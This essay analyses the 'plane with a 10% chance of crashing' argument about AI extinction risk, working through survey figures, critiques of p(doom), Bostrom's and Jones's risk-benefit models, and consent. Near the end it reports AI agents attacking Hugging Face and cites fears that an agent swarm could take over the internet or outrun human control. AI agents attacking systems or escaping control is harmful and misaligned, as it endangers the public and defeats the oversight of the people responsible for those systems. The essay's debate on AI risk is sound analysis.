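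Later that month they wrote an essay for The New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone aboard. According to the essay, half of the AI researchers in a survey had put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 10% or more. They concluded that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

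The comparison returned in September 2026, the week millions of people learned that AI researchers share such estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It invites readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

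In the Boeing version, the danger comes from planes that nobody has built yet, so a passenger could stay on the current plane and still want Boeing to stop work on the new model. This version is closer to what researchers have estimated, since their survey answers are about future AI, not current chatbots.

### The argument written out

The plane question is a subjunctive tu quoque, and it fits the schema that Anderson and colleagues proposed:

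1. You accept that AI has about a 10% chance of killing everyone.
2. You are content for companies to go on developing it.
3. If a plane had a 10% chance of crashing, you would refuse to board.
4. The boarding gate is at least as good a place to judge such a risk from as your present position.
5. So you are wrong to be content about AI, or you have no good grounds for it.

The premise about the boarding gate holds only if the two risks are alike in the other relevant ways. The argument also requires the person to accept the 10% figure. Most readers of The New York Times in 2023 had no p(doom), so Harari and colleagues had to supply one on the researchers' authority. It therefore matters what the researchers said.

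### What "half say 10%" meant

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. Three of the survey's questions relate to extinction.

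| What respondents estimated | Who received the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of machines better and cheaper than workers at every task is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | respondents generally | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | a random subset (149 answered) | 5% |
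| Chance that human inability to control future AI causes the same outcome | another random subset (162 answered) | 10% |

Harari and colleagues described the question about AI advances, but the 10% median they cited came from the question about losing control. On the question they described, half of the respondents gave 5% or more. They could have cited the 48% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, though such an outcome doesn't have to mean extinction. They also left out the 25% who put that chance at zero.

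The two medians are in an odd order, because extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI and so can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that this could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that a more specific story sounds more likely. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, adds that the median was close to the divide between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%. A few different respondents could have moved it from one figure to the other.

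Harari and colleagues were generous in calling the respondents top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. The respondents had published at good conferences, but many had no part in building the systems the essay was about, so they lacked the specific knowledge that engineers have of a plane they built.

Critics soon attacked the claim. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check, and Sundin complained in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that Harari, Harris and others were repeating something untrue. Critics usually object to the number of people involved, since half of 162 is 81, or about 2% of the researchers AI Impacts had contacted.

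The objection is right about the headline, because 81 people are not half of a profession, but it is weaker against the estimate. AI Impacts chose at random who would see each question, and if the 162 people are a random sample, the margin of error on "half" is about 8 percentage points either way. Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that few people answered each question because few received it, not because the rest refused. In the next survey, in 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

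The people who didn't reply are a bigger problem, because researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, estimated the possible effect in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, he estimated, the true share giving at least a 10% chance would be about 20%, compared with 40% in the survey.

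Grace thinks the true bias is much smaller. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and people who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked nearly the same question before an event about the risk, gave an average of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. The Harvard result is roughly what to expect when interest in the subject decides who takes part.

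Other critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the objection that asking people for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". Only 4% of the people the team approached took part, according to Grace, so non-response is a worse problem for this survey. Both results can still be true, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry most about misinformation.

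The most recent AI Impacts survey dates from 2024, and Grace and colleagues released it in 2026. They surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% had given at least 10%, depending on the wording. "Half say 10%" was therefore a careless description of the 2022 results, but it fairly describes the 2024 results if the speaker also mentions disempowerment.

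Those words weaken the comparison with the plane, because people could survive permanent disempowerment, terrible as it would be. Grace concedes that respondents may have put much of their probability on outcomes other than literal extinction, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The disputes about sampling matter less to the passenger. Suppose only a fifth of the engineers say 10% and all the others say zero. The average is 2%, or one crash in fifty flights, and a sensible passenger would still refuse to board. To justify boarding, a critic has to argue that the engineers' estimates deserve little or no weight.

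### Whether these numbers are odds at all

Two writers argued this in the week after the Axios article. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) says that anyone who states a probability in public implies that they have expertise and evidence. In the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, accepts that probabilities can help people keep track of their own beliefs. He doesn't object to warnings about AI, but he wants people to give them without numbers.

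In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues against the comparison with planes. She writes that the odds of dying in a crash rest on more than a century of aviation records, whereas a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks surveying more experts doesn't help, because combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They think forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches about AI extinction more credible than anyone else's.

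They are right that the 10% is a credence and not a frequency. The risk of dying on a real flight can be measured as a frequency. *Ice, Confusion, and the 38,000 Foot Crash* (Means, 2024), a conference talk about an air disaster, cites research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that put this risk at 1 in 13.7 million per flight between 2018 and 2022. Barnett and Reig Torra could calculate it because there had been many flights and a few crashes.

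But the odds in the plane question aren't a crash frequency either. The passenger hears only what the engineers believe, not how many earlier flights crashed. If the plane were a new design on its first flight, there would be no crash statistics. If half of the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10%, a passenger who dismissed this as a hunch and boarded would be making a mistake. A new aircraft's lack of a safety record is a reason to test it more before anyone sells a ticket.

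Similarly, Grace argues that governments that rush or regulate a technology are betting on some guess about the future, whether or not they write it down. Anyone who says "go ahead" is acting as though the probability of disaster is below the threshold B/(B + L). Dismissing a 10% estimate as baseless doesn't justify acting this way, because a skeptic who says nobody can know the probability can't then treat it as one in a million.

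This seems to me the best answer to the objection, but it doesn't restore the 10% to full strength.

Aircraft engineers have earned trust by being right about aircraft, but AI researchers have no such record of predicting extinction. Grace herself says that the forecasts are rough and that experts contradict themselves when questions are worded differently. Axios notes that people inside a lab can use 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain. A 10% estimate from an AI researcher should therefore change a listener's beliefs less than the same estimate from someone who built the plane.

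Grace also discusses a 2023 study in which people's estimates depended heavily on the format of the question. When the researchers gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the stated probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. If a 5% estimate fell by a factor of a million, it would become 1 in 20 million, and the plane in the analogy would be about as safe as an ordinary one.

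Grace doubts that this explains the survey results. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought hard about the subject give about the same answers as those who haven't, or slightly higher ones, and she knows of only one study that found the effect. Still, people whose answers can shift that far probably had no settled number in mind, so it is hard to call them inconsistent for not acting on one.

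### Who owes an answer

The charge applies to someone who accepts the 10% risk, would stay off the plane, and sees no need for any action on AI. That person may be right, but they need to give a reason for treating the two cases differently. The charge doesn't apply to a skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million, because they reject the first premise.

Researchers who answered 10% seem especially open to this charge. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, complains that machine-learning researchers show far too little concern in public, given that half of them put a 10% chance on their work ending in existential catastrophe. A reply to the post questions whether the survey supports that inference, since a survey answer may not be a person's considered judgment. For example, a researcher might reach 10% by following an argument while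 distrusting long arguments about the future in general.

Many researchers do want action. In 2024, 72% favored more safety research, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% and wants to slow down is acting much like a passenger who asks to delay the flight.

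The most promising reason to grant the 10% and still want no action is AI's potential benefit. A passenger who cancels a trip usually loses only a day or so, which makes the acceptable risk of death on a flight tiny. Advanced AI might offer a great deal more. Harari and colleagues reply that the height of the "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses, but the threshold for acceptable risk already accounts for that collapse.

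An airline passenger can also refuse to board, but members of the public can't escape the risk from AI by refusing to use a chatbot, because a catastrophe would kill users and non-users alike. Only governments and companies, acting together or under pressure, can stop the risk from being taken. Someone who looks content with the risk may have no way to decline it, so the question has more force when the person answering runs an AI company or writes the regulations for one.

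The risk from AI looks worse than the risk from the plane when we consider consent. Everyone aboard a flight chose to be there, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk. They are more like people who live under the flight path. A skeptic therefore can't use this difference to explain why we should tolerate more risk from AI than from aviation.

The plane's 10% risk also applies to a single trip of a few hours, whereas most of the survey questions set no time limit. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, each day would carry a risk of about 1 in 350,000, equivalent to taking 40 flights a day at Barnett and Reig Torra's rate. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk at over 10% within a decade, which would be equivalent to about 400 flights a day. The plane question therefore exaggerates how soon the danger comes, but a 10%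 estimate remains far above the risk of ordinary flying even after correcting for time. The risk could also be uneven, staying close to zero until someone builds a certain kind of system and becoming high soon afterward.

### Asking AI to be as safe as flying

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians by University of Queensland researchers, in which 94% said they expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

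The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because few people will tell a pollster that a product should be less safe than a plane. The question about a 1% risk is more informative because it includes a benefit in return. If the other half of the sample would accept that trade, at least 44% of respondents both asked for aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% risk, which is 300,000 times the 1-in-30-million risk per flight that Noetel cites. They probably want ordinary products to be very safe but would tolerate more danger for an extraordinary reward, which is the policy the threshold implies, though they could be contradicting themselves.

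Noetel also writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. He compares the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. Five crashes a day, with about 330 people on each plane, would also kill about 600,000 people a year.

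Noetel gives the forecasters' range for a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% to 12%. Multiplying 2% by eight billion people and dividing by 75 years gives 2.1 million deaths a year, or 14,000 times aviation's toll. That is too high, so he must be assuming that some catastrophes leave survivors. His range fits the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. The experts put these chances at 12% and 3%. The reconstruction below assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people.

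| Step | Forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from extinction | 0.38% × 8 billion = 30 million | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million |
| Expected deaths from lesser catastrophes | 1.75% × 800 million = 14 million | 9% × 800 million = 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year over 75 years | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Divided by aviation's 150 deaths a year | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

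These round to Noetel's 4,000 and 30,000, which suggests that he calculated them in a similar way, though other assumptions could produce the same totals.

The conversion treats credences as death rates, which is what Shendruk objects to. It also spreads one possible disaster evenly over 75 years. Five crashes a day would be a steady loss that investigators could study and engineers could fix, whereas an AI catastrophe might give no warning and leave nobody to learn from it. The choice of aviation data matters less. A risk of 1 in 30 million and 150 deaths a year imply about 4.5 billion passenger journeys. At 1 in 13.7 million, the same number of journeys would mean about 330 deaths a year, and the factor of 4,000 would fall to about 1,800.

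Noetel's passenger is also much safer than Harari's. With 600,000 deaths in 4.5 billion journeys, the risk of dying on any one flight would be about 1 in 7,500, compared with Harari's 1 in 10. Most people would probably still refuse to fly, but the forecasters' estimates support a much lower risk than the one in The New York Times.

By the same arithmetic, AI would be as safe as flying if the chance of extinction by 2100 were about 1 in 710,000. Expected deaths from AI, ignoring lesser catastrophes, would then equal aviation's 150 a year. A skeptic who puts the chance at one in a million expects about 107 deaths a year, so they can agree with the 94% of Australians and still think AI is safe enough.

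## Accepting a high risk for a large benefit

A passenger who refuses to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing can go home and expect to live for decades. Some people who accept a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI still want to build it because they don't think going without it is safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) made the most detailed version of this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which surprised many readers because he had spent much of his career warning about extinction.

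Bostrom rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is in no danger. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years. He argues that everyone is in roughly this position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

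The airline question would match this view if every passenger were terminally ill and the plane were flying to the only hospital that could cure them. Many people would board that plane despite a 10% chance of a crash.

### The simplest version of the model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also assumes that superintelligence would make it possible to reverse aging. People now have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live for about another 1,400 years on average.

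Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and a failed launch kills everyone. If x is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97.1%, which is the threshold B/(B + L) again, with 1,360 years to gain and 40 to lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33.3%.

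Readers focused on the 97% figure. Bostrom replied that he was only showing that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk if his assumptions held, not calling such a risk acceptable. One of those assumptions is that everybody gets the treatment. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Averaged over eight billion people, their extra years would come to about four and a half hours per person, and the cutoff would fall from 97% to about 1 in 78,000.

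### Choosing when to launch

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. Let p be the probability of disaster if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. For a reduction of 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is

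t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they do best to launch immediately.

With a 20% risk and 10% progress a year, that expression is 0.2 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about eight months. The wait is short because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Another year of safety work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so those deaths lower the average chance of survival by about two points.

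At a 50% risk, the best wait is 9.4 years. At the 10% risk in the airline question, the best choice under the same formula is to launch at once. If safety work halved the risk every year instead of reducing it by a tenth, the best wait from a starting risk of 10% would be about 19 months, by which time the risk would be 3.4%.

The eight-month wait depends on the assumptions. It becomes 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. In a more elaborate version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to pause for a few months or years at that point.

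He adds that the analysis doesn't on its own imply any particular policy. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted in the online discussion that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration anyway. A few days later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized the paper in *Import AI 445*. He wrote in the headline that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it", but added that a pause might make sense near the end.

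### How much risk faster growth is worth

Many people who favor rapid development expect AI to make everyone richer, and say less about living to 1,400. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. (The paper, which came out in a journal in 2024, has no connection with Harris and Raskin's talk of almost the same name.)

His answer depends on how quickly extra money stops making life better. He describes the value of a year of life with a standard utility function:

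u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person, with the current American average set to 1. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a value of zero. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year, without limit. When γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c, so the value of a year stays below ū however rich people get.

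Jones sets ū to fit estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American, or six times average consumption. He writes v(c) for this ratio, which rises as people get richer. In his first model, running AI for another year makes consumption grow by g but carries a probability δ (delta) of ending the world. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth, both measured in years of consumption.

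If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should run the AI until v(c) rises from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, that happens when people are about 55 times richer, after 40 years and a 33% cumulative chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it happens when they are 57% richer, after four and a half years and a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2% instead, the expected loss is already greater than the growth at the start, so nobody should run the AI at all.

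Jones's example shows that two people can agree completely about the danger and about economic growth, and still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. He says he made up the values of δ, so the 33% isn't an estimate.

### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year. He also discounts the future by a net 1% a year, which added to the death rate gives a total discount rate of 2%.

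Take γ = 2. A year of life at today's consumption then scores 6, and the limit ū is 7. Adding up all future years gives:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The 350 is the total if every year scored the maximum of 7. The number subtracted from it allows for the years before people become very rich. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is greater than 325, that is, if δ is below 4.9%.

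The table repeats the calculation for other benefits. Jones reports all of these cutoffs except the one for longer lives with ordinary growth, which comes from putting 2% growth into his formula.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Total | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption, immediately | 350 | 7.1% |
| Ordinary 2% growth, death rate halved | 438.1 | 25.8% |
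| 10% growth, death rate halved | 458.0 | 29.0% |

In Jones's model, even infinite wealth adds only 25 points to the 325 that people would get without AI, because a year of life already scores 6 out of a possible 7 and ordinary growth would close most of the gap. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, so people get 6 or 7 points a year for many more years. Jones says that mortality and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". People are risking years of life to gain more of them, and the extra years don't lose value the way extra money does.

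For faster growth alone, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic and 1.9% when γ is 3. If the death rate also halves, the cutoffs are 57% and 26.5%. Accepting a 10% risk of extinction just to get rich faster therefore requires close to logarithmic utility, but accepting the same risk to double lifespans does not. Jones finds the assumption of near-logarithmic utility unappealing because it would make infinite consumption worth any risk short of certain extinction.

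People who accept such a risk need to value the extra years at close to their full worth, and not everyone does. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a $10,000 bonus for heads. When he includes this kind of caution in one version of his model, the best wait at a 20% risk rises from zero to about 13 months. The change is fairly small because a person can discount 1,400 extra years heavily and still want them.

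### People who haven't been born

A heart patient who dies on the operating table is survived by their children, but if a superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no future generations. Jones acknowledges that his calculation ignores this difference. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he says many people would want a lower cutoff for extinction risk.

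One commenter on Bostrom's paper restated the point as an offer to kill 97% of people now and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Under Bostrom's simplest model, this has the same value as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Most people would find the offer monstrous, but it is arguably the better option because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave people very unequal. Both points are fair, but neither explains why extinction would be no worse than the same number of deaths with survivors.

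In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the omission strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. In 2003 Bostrom argued that very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Bostrom now says that the person-affecting view is only one component of his view, that it deserves its own analysis, and that he left the other components for a later paper. Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, since an AI catastrophe could come before the second is published.

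Bostrom also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems right, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. As another commenter put it, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile, even if all the people now alive lived happily.

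People with a little concern for future generations would wait much longer. Someone in the same discussion recalculated the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this time for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. They would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

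Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, eventually to zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. This second result depends on the assumption that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it a century later than AI would, extinction would prevent nearly all of those longer lives, while hurrying to build AI would add only the ones in the first hundred years.

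### Consent

A patient agrees to the risk of surgery, but nobody has asked humanity whether it accepts the risk from AI. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates recklessness with a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and the two family members in the back seat. Any sane passenger would decline. The driver asks for consent, but risking three lives to save five minutes is a terrible bargain even if everybody agrees to it, so the example doesn't isolate the role of consent.

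Kulveit raised a similar objection with Bostrom directly, saying that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the tradeoffs can help a patient choose without settling who gets to decide. This is a good defense of writing the paper. It wouldn't justify a company launching a superintelligence because the numbers looked favorable, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate without the patient's consent.

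Some evidence suggests people would refuse. Half of the Australians in the Queensland survey wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change, whereas Bostrom's simplest model puts the cutoff for 20 extra years at 33%. Perhaps they hadn't thought it through, or they care about grandchildren who don't exist yet. Häggström says that overruling people because they are confused about what they really want is a kind of paternalism, which he won't accept when everyone's life is at stake.

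Even well-informed and entirely selfish people would disagree about how much risk to accept. By the same arithmetic, a person with five years left to live should accept a risk of up to 80% for 20 more years, and a person with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch. Requiring a majority doesn't ensure that everyone consents to the risk they face, because a young majority could vote to wait and some of the old would die as a result. It is still fairer than leaving the choice to whichever company is able to launch first.

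Critics can also make a different charge of inconsistency, based on the lack of consent. Someone who thinks a surgeon must never operate without the patient's permission, however good the odds, has to explain why an AI developer may put people at risk without their permission.

### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient who could have the same operation next year from a much better surgeon would be foolish to have it today. Similarly, if delaying AI reduces the risk without losing much, the benefits are a reason to build it eventually but don't justify taking the present risk. Jones agrees that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and to apply calculations like his only then.

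Bostrom's timing model allows for delay but overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The higher rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over all ages, whereas most people alive today are young enough to be very unlikely to die in the next few years.

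Putting 0.78% into his formula in place of 2.5%, with safety work still cutting the risk by 10% a year, changes the results considerably:

| Risk of disaster if launched today | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.78% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | about 4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | about 11 years |

The longer waits are slightly too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, someone who cares only about people now alive, and who thinks the risk is 10% and falling by a tenth each year, has good reason to wait a few years. They should launch at once only if they expect safety work to reduce the risk much more slowly.

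Bostrom also doubts that a real pause would go as planned, and he lists more than a dozen ways it could backfire. For example, the work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programs, chips might pile up and make progress more sudden when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A commenter objected that most of these describe a failed pause, and so don't count against a successful one. But anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider the risk that it will fail. Bostrom finds it most attractive for the leading developer to use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, though he notes that such leads are now only a few months.

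Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer. He estimates that if doctors were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, people could spend 50 more years on AI safety with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. He thinks such progress has been slow so far. Someone who expects it to speed up should be less willing to gamble on AI, even if they share Bostrom's values.

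### Stating the benefit

Someone who accepts Bostrom's premises can answer the airline question. They would refuse the flight because it would save them only a day or two, and they would accept a 10% risk from AI because it offers many centuries of life to people who would otherwise die. They count only people alive now. Critics can call the centuries fanciful and the value judgment callous, and the argument from delay may show that they should launch later than they think. But they apply the same rule to AI and to the flight, so the comparable-odds charge fails against them. It also fails against someone who wants only faster growth, if they accept that wealth keeps improving life at the rate logarithmic utility implies.

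The charge holds against anyone who accepts the 10% estimate, would refuse to board the plane, and says only that the benefits of AI will be enormous. With γ = 2, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a 10% risk, so they have to say what the benefit is, who gets it and how much it is worth compared with everyone's life. They also can't rely on Bostrom's numbers while claiming to act for humanity's long-term future, because those numbers don't include it.

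## The charge that those who warn do not act on their warnings

Some of the people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more work for the companies that build it. Critics can point to this conduct instead of guessing whether the same people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The charge is a classic tu quoque, in which someone's actions are held against their words, as when a son answers his father's warning about smoking by pointing out that the father smokes.

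### The events of September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Welch (2026) quoted that sentence the next morning in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

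Several people still in the industry backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that without better alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently. A Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a "doom loop". Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days.

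In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI progress and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to do a large share of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, no better behaved but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

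He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). All this happened weeks before Anthropic's planned public share offering, which Axios said could value the company at $2 trillion.

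### What someone might conclude

A person who notices that Anthropic builds what it calls dangerous can draw at least three conclusions:

- The danger is not real.
- The company does not believe its own warning.
- The company believes its warning and is acting wrongly.

The different versions of this charge can't all be right, because a company that secretly thinks its product is harmless isn't knowingly risking anyone's life. A reply that answers one version may not answer the others.

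The charge gives the least support to the conclusion that the danger is not real. People often build and launch dangerous things out of ambition, haste or a belief that someone else has checked, so their decision to go ahead does not show that a thing is safe. NASA decided to launch *Challenger*, for example, and a seal in one of its booster rockets failed.

Some critics hold that the danger is a fiction, but they don't base their case on hypocrisy. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. He says Silicon Valley spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and now seems to believe it. He complains that reporters assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they make the technology. That is a fair warning about testimony, and it accuses nobody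 of lying. But it can't show that the belief in the danger is false, since people sometimes come to true beliefs for vain reasons. A critic who wants to show that has to argue about what AI systems can do.

### The sales pitch

The popular reading in September was that the warnings were advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI companies have spent enormous sums on a product whose profits are still speculative, so they have to convince investors and customers that it is the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could end civilization sounds powerful, and he writes that if AI can do that, it can surely handle some work emails. In the magazine *Jacobin*, Richard Seymour also interpreted the warnings as a sales pitch.

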